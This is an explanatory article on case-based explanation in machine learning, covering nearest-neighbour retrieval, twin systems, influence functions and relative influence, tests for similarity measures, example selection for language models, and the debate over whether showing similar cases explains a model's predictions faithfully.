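# Explaining predictions by similar cases: representative examples, over-generalisation and sparse groups

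## What a case-based explanation is

A case-based explanation, also called an example-based explanation, accounts for a model's prediction by showing past cases that resemble the one at hand. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their reasons when they refuse a loan. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, looked for kinds of explanation that could plausibly satisfy the European rule and chose four, one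 of which was showing a similar case.

*Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against case-based explanation altogether, quotes two short examples from research of the text people read. One concerns a criminal defendant: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)." In the other, an insurer tells a customer, Sarah, why she did not get the cheapest premium, and compares her with a previous customer called Claire.

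Iliana's explanation is a count. Ten people in the training set (the past records from which the model learned) match her, and six of them went on to offend again. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) built the model from five features: race, age band, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, a band for the number of prior convictions, and whether the person had juvenile convictions. With two racial groups, five age bands and five bands of prior convictions, there are only 200 possible combinations. The 4,222 training cases average about 21 per combination, so exact matches are easy to find. Defendants described as "identical" match on these five features, but may differ in everything else a judge would ask about.

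The count also doesn't show how the model made its prediction. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature value a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the person and turns the sum into a probability. It learned those weights from all the training cases together. To produce the explanation, a separate program, not the model, looked up Iliana's ten matches afterwards and calculated that 60% of them reoffended.

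Binns and colleagues invented a car insurance scenario to study how fair people find such decisions. Sarah, the customer, is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. The insurer attributes its decision to thousands of similar cases and, instead of giving a rate, describes one of them. Claire was 38, had 18 years of experience, drove 850 miles a month with a quarter of her trips at night, and had one accident in the following year. Sarah learns how one comparable driver fared, but not how the thousands of others did, why the insurer picked Claire, or whether mileage, speeding or night driving counted against her. She had once been in an accident that was not her fault, and she can't tell whether Claire had too, or whether it matters. Nobody could have answered these questions, because there was no model behind the scenario.

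### Cases, similarity and neighbours

A *case* is one recorded instance, usually from the training data, with its features and its known outcome. The *similarity measure* is the rule for deciding which cases count as close to the one being explained. For Iliana, the program first looked for a record that matched on every feature, and fell back on the closest one when none did. The *nearest neighbours* are the *k* cases closest to the one being explained under a given similarity measure, where the designer chooses *k*. Whether Claire is among Sarah's nearest neighbours depends on the measure, and an insurer that gave heavy weight to past accidents might have matched Sarah with someone else.

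### The origin in case-based reasoning

Case-based explanation descends from case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by reusing the solutions to old ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace its roots in artificial intelligence to Roger Schank's theory of how memories of earlier episodes guide people through new ones. The earliest system they would count as a case-based reasoner is CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

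Aamodt and Plaza describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In their example, a doctor examining a patient remembers another she treated two weeks ago for the same important symptoms (retrieve). She reuses that diagnosis and treatment, adjusting them where the two patients differ (reuse). If the treatment fails, she corrects it (revise). She then remembers what happened so that she can use it when another patient has those symptoms (retain).

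An explanation covers only part of the cycle. Dodge includes only retrieval and reuse. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) write that the user generally sees only the output of the retrieve step. The two accounts differ on who does the reusing. The insurer's program shows Claire's record, and Sarah has to work out what Claire's accident implies about a driver three years younger who drives 50 miles less a month. An explanation omits the later steps because the prediction already exists and nobody is proposing a solution to test. In the full cycle, people discover a misleading precedent when the treatment doesn't work, but an explanation stops before anything could expose a bad comparison.

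Cases also hold less information than they used to. Aamodt and Plaza expected a typical case to hold rich information with some internal structure, and they would not have called a row of feature values with a class label typical. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis alongside the patient's features. Each of Iliana's ten matches is a row of five values and an outcome. Aamodt and Plaza called reasoning from such records instance-based reasoning, and observed that it needs a relatively large number of them to make up for the missing background knowledge.

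### When the cases are the computation

One family of models predicts directly from similar cases. A *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training cases instead of learning weights as a logistic regression does. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) explains that the classifier first finds the nearest neighbours of a new case, then uses their outcomes to predict the outcome of the new one.

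Finding them takes a distance. In Cunningham and Delany's basic version, the distance between the new case **q** and a stored case **x**ᵢ is

$$d(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{x}_i)=\sum_{f} w_f\,\delta(q_f,x_{if})$$

where the sum runs over the features *f*, and *w* is the weight that the designer gives each feature. For a category such as charge degree, δ is 0 if the two cases agree and 1 if they don't. For a number, it is the size of the difference, after the designer has rescaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 so that miles do not swamp years.

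As an illustration with invented ranges, suppose the ages in the data span 60 years, driving experience 50 years, monthly mileage 2,000 miles and the share of night driving 100 percentage points. The differences between Sarah and Claire, each divided by its range, are 3/60, 1/50, 50/2,000 and 5/100. With equal weights of 1, they add up to a distance of 0.145. The classifier calculates this distance for every other stored driver and keeps the *k* drivers with the smallest distances.

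The neighbours then vote on the prediction. Suppose *k* is 3 and Sarah's other two neighbours, at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, have had no accident. A simple majority predicts no accident, by two to one. Cunningham and Delany also describe distance-weighted voting, in which each neighbour's vote counts for 1 divided by its distance. Claire's vote is then worth about 6.9 and the other two together about 5.8, so the prediction changes to an accident. The same three cases can produce opposite predictions depending on the voting rule, which Sarah would not see if the insurer showed her only the cases.

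Still, under either rule, only the three neighbours determine the prediction. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the simple version as giving equal weight to the *k* nearest cases and zero weight to every other case. Once the measure is fixed, an insurer could delete every driver outside the three without changing Sarah's prediction. Showing her those three drivers and their outcomes therefore shows her the cases that produced it.

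### Soundness and completeness

Dodge and colleagues borrow two terms from earlier work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues for judging whether an explanation is faithful to its model. *Soundness* is how accurately an explanation describes the model, and *completeness* is how much of the model it describes. Kulesza and colleagues found that people understood a system best when explanations were high in both, but completeness makes an explanation longer and more complex, which can hurt performance and user experience.

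For a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier, showing the neighbours is a sound explanation, and Dodge names this as one of the few circumstances in which case-based explanations are sound. The explanation is incomplete without the distance measure, the feature weights and the voting rule. A designer can also spoil it by showing too few of the neighbours. If the insurer used the simple majority and showed Sarah only Claire, Sarah would see the one neighbour who voted against the prediction.

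Other models don't have this property. Six of Iliana's ten matches did reoffend, but citing them is an unsound explanation of how a logistic regression reached its prediction. Dodge and colleagues rate case-based explanation the least sound of the four styles they compared. Models with the property are also rare in practice. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, *k*-nearest neighbours had no category of its own, and Dodge infers from the size of "Other" that at most 3.3% of submissions used it. A case-based explanation therefore usually comes from a second procedure running beside the model, an arrangement that Poché and colleagues call a twin system. The explanation's soundness then depends on how closely the designer ties the retrieval of cases to what the model computes.

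Some defenders would reply that a case need not reveal the mechanism to be useful. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake distinguish transparency, which is understanding how the system produced its answer, from justification, which is understanding why the answer is a good one. In 2019 Dodge and colleagues wrote that researchers consider cases effective at justifying a decision, though perhaps insufficient to explain how the model works. In 2022, however, Dodge wrote that cases describe a decision without justifying it. The later view seems too strong as a general rule, since the record of comparable people is surely some evidence about whether a prediction is reasonable, though it can be weak evidence. With six reoffenders out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so Iliana's group could be fairly low-risk or very high-risk.

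### Other cases one can show

Cases can also be chosen for reasons other than resemblance. An *influential example* is a training case whose removal or reweighting would change the prediction most, and it may look nothing like the person the prediction is about. Poché and colleagues note that cases the model fits badly tend to score high on influence, so the most influential example can be an outlier. A developer can use such a case to decide what to check in the training data, but Poché and colleagues also find influential examples harder to interpret than similar ones.

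A *counterfactual* case is the closest recorded case for which the model makes a different prediction, such as a driver much like Sarah who did get the cheapest premium. A *semi-factual* case is the farthest recorded case for which the model still makes the same prediction, such as a driver who hardly ever goes out at night and was refused anyway. Both help show where the prediction changes, which a designer who only retrieves similar cases may ignore.

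All of these can serve as local explanations, meaning explanations of a single prediction. An auditor who wants to know what the insurer's refused customers look like as a group needs cases that summarise the group instead. A *prototype* is a case chosen to stand for many others in a dataset or class. A *criticism* is a case chosen because the prototypes represent its region of the data badly. Among refused drivers, the prototypes might be a teenager with a new licence and a commuter with a very high mileage, and a criticism might be a retired teacher who drives twice a week.

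Prototypes that summarise a dataset do not necessarily explain a model. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model. If an insurer replaced its model, prototypes chosen this way would stay the same, so they cannot show how either model treats anyone. Designers can instead use the model's outputs to help choose prototypes, or build a classifier that compares each new case with its prototypes. In such a classifier, the prototypes also help explain individual predictions.

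Three failures matter most to people who build or judge case-based explanations. First, some data have no representative examples, because the cases vary in so many ways that any small set of prototypes describes most of the others badly. Second, people *over-generalise*, inferring a broader or more regular pattern from the cases they see than the data or the model supports. Sarah would do this if she concluded from Claire's case that drivers in their late thirties tend to crash. Third, a *subpopulation*, which is a group of cases that share some features, may be sparse, meaning that the data contain few of its cases. The nearest recorded cases may then differ greatly from the person in question and misrepresent what the model does with people like her.

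## Finding the similar cases for one prediction

A designer who wants to show similar cases has to choose a similarity measure, and that choice can change which outcome the user sees. Suppose a lender's model assesses an applicant aged 30 with an income of 50,000. Two past cases are candidates for the explanation. In case A, the applicant was 60 with an income of 51,000, and the lender approved the loan. In case B, the applicant was 31 with an income of 40,000, and the lender refused it.

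One common measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distance from the applicant to A is √(1² + 30²), or 30.0, and the distance to B is √(10² + 1²), or 10.0. B is nearer, so the applicant sees a refusal. Now suppose the model ignores age and the designer leaves it out of the distance too. A is then 1 away and B is 10 away, so the applicant sees an approval, even though the applicant, the records and the prediction are the same as before.

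Rescaling the features, as Cunningham and Delany do, can still leave B nearer because it takes no account of how much the model relies on each feature. If incomes in the data span 200 and ages span 60 years, A is 0.50 away after rescaling and B is 0.05 away. A can become the nearer case even if the model still relies on age a little. If the designer multiplies the squared age difference by a weight and leaves the weight on income at 1, A is nearer (on the original numbers) once the age weight falls below about 0.11.

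### Raw features, weighted features and internal representations

The simplest way to measure similarity is to compare raw features. A loan officer can check the comparison by hand. The program doesn't need access to the model, so it would retrieve case B whichever model the lender used.

A twin system tries to fix this by taking the weights from the model. Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny, who coined the term, pair a neural network with a *k*-nearest-neighbours program that runs on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the designer then extracts a measure of how much each feature mattered to the network and uses it to weight the search for neighbours. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) gives the example of house prices, where location may matter much more than floor space. The search should then rank a house of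 a different size in the same district above one of the same size in another district.

The idea is older than its name, and *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, traces it to a South Korean group that began comparing ways of extracting the weights in about 1999. One of the group's more successful methods, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero and measures how much the network's predictions change. It produces *global* weights, a single set for the whole dataset. But a network might rely heavily on age for applicants under 25 and hardly at all for anyone older, and a global weight averages over the two groups. *Local* weights can differ from one query to the next. In 2005 Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham obtained them by making many slightly altered copies of the query, collecting the network's prediction for each copy, fitting a linear model to the results,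 and using the model's coefficients as the weights.

Kenny and Keane's own method compares *contributions*. In a linear model, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$c_i = w_i x_i$$

where *x* is the value of the feature and *w* is the model's weight for it. If the lender's model multiplies income by 1 and age by 0, the applicant's contributions are (50, 0), case A's are (51, 0) and case B's are (40, 0). Euclidean distance on these numbers makes A the nearest case, as it should. For a neural network, a separate technique has to work out each feature's contribution to each prediction, and the program then looks for training cases with a similar pattern of contributions.

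Kenny and Keane tested the weights by measuring how often the nearest-neighbours twin predicted the same outcome as the network. They compared three global and four local methods, and the twin agreed with the network most often when it used the contributions method. According to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), the best variant used DeepLIFT, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. This agreement is useful evidence that the weights reflect the network, but it doesn't make the cases a sound explanation, because two programs can reach the same outcome in different ways. Kenny and Keane themselves place their approach closer to justification than to transparency.

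The retrieved cases can still help diagnose errors. In one example, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training cases are images labelled 0 that look very like a cursive 6. Seeing them gives a developer reason to suspect a specific problem in the training data, which the wrong answer alone would not suggest.

Images are harder to compare than loan applications because a single pixel means little on its own. Designers therefore often compare a neural network's internal representations of the images. The network passes its input through successive layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. Two photographs of dogs in different poses may differ at almost every pixel and still produce similar activations in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.

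*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) notes that most methods that retrieve examples for a network compare activations directly. The contributions method instead multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and compares the products. Activations with no bearing on the prediction then drop out of the comparison, and the neighbours tend to be cases that the network assigns to the same class using similarly important features. Keane and colleagues write that the method has done well across many classification and regression problems, but they are reviewing their own work.

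### Cases that shaped the prediction

All the measures so far are based on resemblance. The direct way to find influential cases instead is to remove one training case, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, then repeat this for every other case. With 55,000 training cases, that means retraining the model 55,000 times.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a shortcut from robust statistics. It estimates the effect of giving a training case slightly more weight, without any retraining. The influence of a training case *z* on the loss for a query *q* is

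$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=-\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

The *loss* is a number for how badly the model does on a case. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left.

- *g*<sub>z</sub> is the *gradient* of the loss for the training case, calculated at the parameters that the model has learned. It gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise the loss on *z* fastest, and its length gives how fast. A case that the model already fits well has a short gradient.
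- H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training cases curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, with the minus sign, turns the gradient into an estimate of how the parameters would move if *z* counted for more. They move a long way in directions that the other training cases do little to pin down.
- *g*<sub>q</sub> is the gradient for the query, and it converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the query. Nobody knows yet how a new applicant's loan will turn out, so the designer uses the model's prediction as the outcome here.

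A negative result means that extra weight on *z* would lower the loss on the query, so *z* supports the prediction. Removing a case cuts its weight by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases, so the estimated change in loss after removal is −𝓘/*n*. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, instead gives supporting cases a positive score, so designers should check which sign their software uses.

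Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one wrongly classified test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They also found that many training images with the same label as the test image were harmful. If the test image was a 7, a training 7 in a very different style could make the model less confident that the test image was a 7. A designer who retrieved cases only by resemblance would miss such effects.

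The theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Neural networks generally violate these assumptions, but Koh and Liang still got useful estimates from a convolutional network, a type designed for images. But several later studies found that influence functions sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly for deep networks that have not finished converging. In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues offered a partial explanation, which is that a retrained network may drift away from the original one. The estimates agreed better with a measure of removal that penalises such drift.

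### Why outliers top the ranking

A more awkward problem for explanation is that mislabelled records and the outliers that Poché and colleagues warn of tend to rank highest by influence, even when the influence estimates are accurate.

Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression with two classes shows why. One factor in a training case's influence is the probability that the model gives to the outcome that the case did not have. Suppose the lender's model gives an ordinary approved applicant a 99% chance of approval, and gives another applicant, whom the lender approved by mistake, a 5% chance. Their factors are 0.01 and 0.95, so the second applicant starts with 95 times the weight. He outranks the first for this query and for many others unless the rest of the formula is more than 95 times larger for her. The Hessian can add to the effect, because a case with an unusual combination of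 features may move the parameters in a direction that few other cases constrain.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) took 10,000 test digits and found, for each one, the training image whose influence most strongly supported a logistic regression's prediction. Only 2,704 different images came up, and on average the model gave their recorded labels a probability of 0.168. Many users with quite different queries would therefore have seen the same odd-looking example.

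Their correction, *relative influence*, divides the influence of a case by the size of the change it would make to the model as a whole:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}(z,q)|}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the estimated movement in the parameters. For a given query, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by the cosine of the angle between that movement and the query's gradient, so only the movement's direction matters. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. An outlier that would move the parameters by 10 units, with a cosine of 0.2, has an influence of 2. A typical case that would move them by 1 unit, with a cosine of 0.9, has an influence of 0.9. The outlier ranks higher by influence, but the typical case ranks higher by relative influence, which is 0.9 for the typical case and 0.2 for the outlier.

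On the same 10,000 digits, relative influence returned 8,582 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.929. Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to guess the language of surnames and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Ordinary influence returned names labelled Russian, such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, that the network had misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov.

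These names look like the nearest neighbours of Vasyukov, so relative influence may just be finding resemblance with more computation. For the digits, between 26% and 35% of its choices were also nearest neighbours by raw pixels. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the overlap was under 6%. Barshan and colleagues also removed the top case for each of 100 test digits and retrained the logistic regression. On average, the loss on the digit rose by 0.0106 for ordinary influence, 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors are around 0.0025, so the order of the three is uncertain. The two kinds of influence differ much more clearly in how much removing the case disturbs the rest of the model. The parameters moved about ten times as far for ordinary influence as for relative influence.

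Whether that makes relative influence better depends on who is using the explanation. The mistakenly approved applicant does affect the model's predictions, and ranking him lower makes this harder for a developer cleaning the data to see. Barshan and colleagues recommend relative influence for end users, but they judged for themselves which examples were more intuitive and ran no user study.

### Tests for a similarity measure

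By 2020 designers had many similarity measures but little basis for choosing among them. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three tests as minimum requirements for such measures.

The *model randomisation test*, which comes from earlier work on image explanations, compares a trained model with an untrained copy whose parameters are random. The program ranks all the training cases by similarity to a query, once with each model. A similarity measure fails if the two rankings are nearly the same, because it then depends little on what the model has learned. The *identical class test* requires the most similar training case to have the outcome that the model predicts for the query, so a measure fails if it selects a dog to explain the prediction "cat". The *identical subclass test* is stricter. The researchers merged the original classes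 at random into two new ones, so that cats and trucks might both belong to class A, and trained a model on the merged classes. For a query that shows a cat, the most similar case must then be a cat, even though a truck would also have the right label.

They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of features, using logistic regressions and neural networks. The success rates below are averages over the experiments for seven of their fourteen measures.

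| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features, Euclidean distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients, dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
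| Gradients, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Raw features were bound to fail the randomisation test because they don't involve the model. The last hidden layer did far better than raw features at finding a case of the same class, but no better at finding one of the same subclass. This may be because the last layer keeps mainly what the network needs to separate its training classes, and discards some of what distinguishes a cat from a truck when both have the same label. A designer who uses the last layer may therefore show users cases that have the same outcome but little else in common.

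The influence function's top-ranked training case had the predicted class only 37% of the time. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to the length of the gradients. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a training case with a very long gradient can rank above a better match even if its direction is barely related to the query's. On CIFAR10, the same few images with very long gradients kept ranking highest regardless of the query. The cosine ignores length, which is why relative influence does better than influence, and the cosine of the gradients does better than their dot product.

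Cosine similarity between gradients clearly performed best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. It treats two cases as similar if learning from either would push the parameters in the same direction. Its near-perfect score on the class test is somewhat suspect, though, because a training case's recorded outcome partly determines its gradient. For logistic regression, the measure equals the cosine between the two cases' features multiplied by the cosine between their prediction errors. With two classes, the second cosine is 1 if the cases have the same outcome and −1 otherwise. If the features are all positive, as pixel values are, a case with the other outcome therefore cannot rank first. The score of 0.753 on the subclass test is better evidence, because the labels don't help there. Prediction errors alone did no better than chance on that test.

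The class test can also penalise a measure for finding a useful case. Hanawa and colleagues use the test to check whether an explanation will convince users, who may lose confidence in a good model if the program shows them a dog to explain a cat. But suppose the lender's model refuses the applicant with an income of 50, and the case most like him in everything the model uses is A, whom the lender approved. Showing A would fail the test, even though the applicant could use A's approval in an appeal. A designer who tuned the measure until it stopped returning such cases would be hiding useful information from applicants.

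A low score for influence functions means that a designer shouldn't present the most influential case as a similar one. Influence functions may still do their own task well, because a contrasting case can strongly affect where a model learns to place a boundary.

Researchers still use the class and subclass tests. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) applies both to newer methods and gives the success rate of a measure that picks at random as 1/*C* for *C* equally common classes. Both tests need class labels, so they cannot be used to evaluate explanations of a model that writes text.

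### Training examples for language models

Influence is also much harder to calculate for language models. The number of operations needed to form and invert the Hessian directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. Researchers who study these models therefore rely heavily on approximations.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, fine-tuned three models of between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which means they trained them further, on examples of instructions and responses. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small number of new parameters and adjusts only those. They calculated gradients for the added parameters alone and compressed each gradient to about 8,000 numbers. Even so, they searched only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, about 86,600 examples.

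An influence method ranks every training example, but a person can read only a few. Explanation systems commonly show the highest-ranked examples, which may be outliers or near-duplicates of one another. Schoenegger and Roth studied how to choose which examples to show, a step that earlier evaluations had mostly skipped. They tested sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples.

To score a set without retraining, they asked how well its gradients can reproduce the gradient of the output that needs explaining. The program mixes the gradients of the chosen examples, using weights that cannot be negative and that add up to 1, and measures how far the mixture is from the target. The *selection relevance score* is

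$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G-At\rVert^2}$$

where *G* is the target gradient, the columns of *A* are the gradients of the chosen examples, *t* holds the weights, and 𝔼 is an average over the outputs. They report it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten. A score of 0 dB means that the set does no better than a blank, a gradient of zero. Higher scores mean that the set carries relevant information, and negative scores mean that it does worse than the blank.

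In sets of ten, random examples scored −2.57 dB, better than the most influential examples picked by DataInf, which approximates influence functions (−22.87 dB), or by LESS, which compares gradients (−22.28 dB). The squared error was almost 200 times the size of the target for DataInf's top ten and less than twice its size for the ten random examples. Random examples also scored better when the researchers combined the results for all four set sizes.

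They also tried BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Its top ten texts scored 22.24 dB, far better than either gradient-based measure, even though BM25 would fail a randomisation test outright because it doesn't use the model.

Much of the gap probably arises because the weights must add up to 1, which prevents the program from shrinking a set of long gradients to fit a short target. Schoenegger and Roth say that other constraints made little difference to the order of the methods in preliminary experiments. The *least* influential examples scored −0.14 dB, which is better than random but so close to zero that they were hardly more informative than a blank. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that examples that share words with the output may have had little or no effect on the model during training, and that relevance alone doesn't make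 an explanation faithful.

To check the relevance score, they trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and tested whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09 across all the sets, but 0.58 among sets that scored above 0 dB. Among those higher-scoring sets, the correlation was around 0.5 for BM25 on each of the three models, but negative for DataInf and LESS on all three. The score seems to work for examples chosen by shared words, but there is little sign yet that it works for examples chosen by influence.

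The researchers also propose a better way of choosing from a ranking. Their program takes the 100 highest-ranked examples and builds up the set one at a time, each time adding the example that best balances a high rank against how well the set represents the rest of the hundred. This raised BM25's sets of ten from 22.24 dB to as much as 30.00 dB. It raised the score for DataInf's most influential examples from −22.87 dB to −19.54 dB at best, still far below random choice. Avoiding near-duplicates helps, but it can't make up for a ranking whose top hundred examples are mostly unsuitable. It is still unknown whether the same holds for much larger models, or for the far bigger bodies of text on which language models first train.

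### A procedure for choosing a measure

The evidence supports the following order of work for a designer.

1. Decide whether the user needs a comparable case or a record that shaped the prediction. A refused applicant usually needs a comparable case, so measure resemblance. A developer hunting for bad data needs ordinary influence functions, outliers included.
2. If the model is itself a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier, use its own distance and weights, and stop here.
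3. Otherwise, build the measure from what the model uses. For a table of features, weight the search by each feature's contribution to the prediction. For images and text, try both the last hidden layer and the cosine between gradients. Keep a measure that ignores the model, such as raw features or shared words, as a baseline.
4. Rank the training cases for a few hundred queries, once with the trained model and once with an untrained copy. Reject the measure if the rankings barely differ.
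5. Count how many different cases come first across those queries. If a handful keep recurring, long gradients are probably dominating the ranking, and a cosine or relative influence should help.
6. Compare the cases with a random selection of the same size, using the number of cases that users will actually see.
7. Fix the measure before looking at the outcomes of the cases it retrieves. A lender free to choose afterwards could show the applicant case A or case B, whichever suited the decision.

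## Checking that the cases reflect how the model decides

A designer can choose a similarity measure carefully and still show users cases that had little to do with the prediction. Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, advises against explaining predictions with cases unless the model is a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier or something like it. He argues that users dislike cases, that the distance between cases means little, that cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that showing them requires access to data that may be private. Leake (2022), a researcher in case-based reasoning, replied later that year in *Case-Based Explanation*. Leake accepts several of the criticisms but thinks they apply mainly to a basic form of the method, or to problems that don't suit it.

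### How people rated the cases

The claim that users dislike cases rests mainly on two studies. Binns and colleagues gave participants stories about people who had received an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan, and asked how fair and how deserved it was. They compared cases with three other styles of explanation. *Input influence* lists the features and how strongly each counted for or against the person. *Sensitivity* states how much a feature would have to change to reverse the decision. *Demographic* explanations give outcome rates for people of the same age, gender or income.

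In one online experiment, 325 people each read 12 stories with a single style of explanation, or with none. The stories affected the ratings so much that they hid any effect of style. In a second experiment, 65 people read about applicants whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving its reasons in a different style. On whether the system had used appropriate factors and a fair process, participants consistently rated explanations by similar cases lower than sensitivity explanations, and occasionally lower than the other styles. In the loan stories, they were also less inclined to think the applicant deserved the refusal when the explanation used similar cases.

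Leake questions whether this matters to an organisation that uses only one style of explanation. He has a point, since a customer like Sarah gets one letter from one insurer. But people may need to compare styles to notice what cases leave out. From a sensitivity explanation, a refused applicant might learn that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. One participant in the interviews before the experiments thought it right for a lender to offer such alternatives. Sarah gets no alternatives of this kind from Claire's record.

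Dodge and colleagues used real predictions from their recidivism model instead of invented stories. They recruited 160 people online, gave each of them one style of explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the software had made its prediction fairly for each of six defendants. Cases scored lower than input influence (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08). Both results miss the usual threshold of 0.05, and they appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on using race as a feature. In 2022 Dodge described cases as "the worst of the bunch" in this study, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

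The same experiment produced some evidence in favour of cases. For two of each participant's six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair, and the drop was larger for the two local styles, sensitivity and cases, than for the two global ones. The difference from input influence was significant for sensitivity (p = 0.02) but again only marginal for cases (p = 0.07).

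It is also unclear what the participants who saw cases had noticed. All these defendants were close to the point where the prediction changes, and the model trained on the original data was only 52% confident about them on average. People with identical features would therefore tend to split almost evenly between reoffending and not, so a participant would see weak support for the prediction. The same would be true of any borderline defendant, whether or not race changed the prediction. A sensitivity explanation mentions race directly, so it suits a reviewer looking for discrimination better.

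Dodge also cites a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. That would be a reason against explaining predictions with cases, even if people liked them.

### Where similar problems have similar solutions

Leake's more important objection is to the problems these studies used. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, and he argues that case-based explanation works only if they do. Whether a particular driver has an accident next year depends heavily on chance, so Claire's accident is a poor guide to whether Sarah will have one, and participants were right to be sceptical. Leake expects cases to work better for more predictable tasks, such as valuing houses. He adds that the stored cases must cover the problem well, and that users need some way to know that they do.

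This condition, applied strictly, would rule out many of the decisions that people most want explained. Reoffending and loan defaults also depend on chance, and the recidivism model was right only about 67% of the time. The condition is easier to meet if the explanation gives a rate. Two drivers can have a similar *risk* of an accident even if only one of them has one, so an insurer could tell Sarah how many of 200 similar drivers had an accident. It could also show her the model's decisions about those drivers. If the model denied Claire the cheapest premium too, Sarah learns something about the model, whatever happened to Claire afterwards.

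### What distance leaves out

One of Dodge's two complaints about distance is that the same distance can matter a great deal in one part of the data and not at all in another. A driver who differs from Sarah by 100 miles a month will get the same result if Sarah's record is far from the *decision boundary*, where the model's prediction changes, but may get the opposite result if her record is close to it. Sarah can't tell from Claire's record alone how close she is to the boundary. Dodge therefore prefers explanations that describe the boundary, as sensitivity explanations do.

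Dodge also complains that the data omit features that matter. Suppose an insurer records how far people drive but not how much they drink. Driver A differs from Sarah by 2 units on both features, driver B by 4 in mileage and 1 in drinking, and driver C by 1 in mileage and 5 in drinking. With both features, the Euclidean distances are 2.8 for A, 4.1 for B and 5.1 for C, so A is the most like Sarah and C the least. With mileage alone, the distances are 2, 4 and 1, so the program would show her C. Dodge contrasts this with chess, where the position on the board is all there is to know.

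Leake replies that researchers have found good ways of representing cases in many fields, and that a program can explain its similarity measure or show cases from both sides of the boundary. This answers the first complaint better than the second, because explaining the measure won't reveal how much Sarah drinks. If the insurer wants an example of a driver whom the model treats like Sarah, C is still a good one, because the model has no data on drinking either, but C is a bad guide to whether Sarah will have an accident.

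### Cases that contradict the prediction

For 16% of the test data in the study by Dodge and colleagues, fewer than half of the identical training cases had the outcome that the model predicted. A participant could therefore read that the model predicted a defendant would reoffend, with the explanation that only 40% of identical people had done so. Dodge and colleagues call such explanations self-refuting. For 24% of the test data, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports the prediction either. Shares from 45% to just under 50% count towards both figures.

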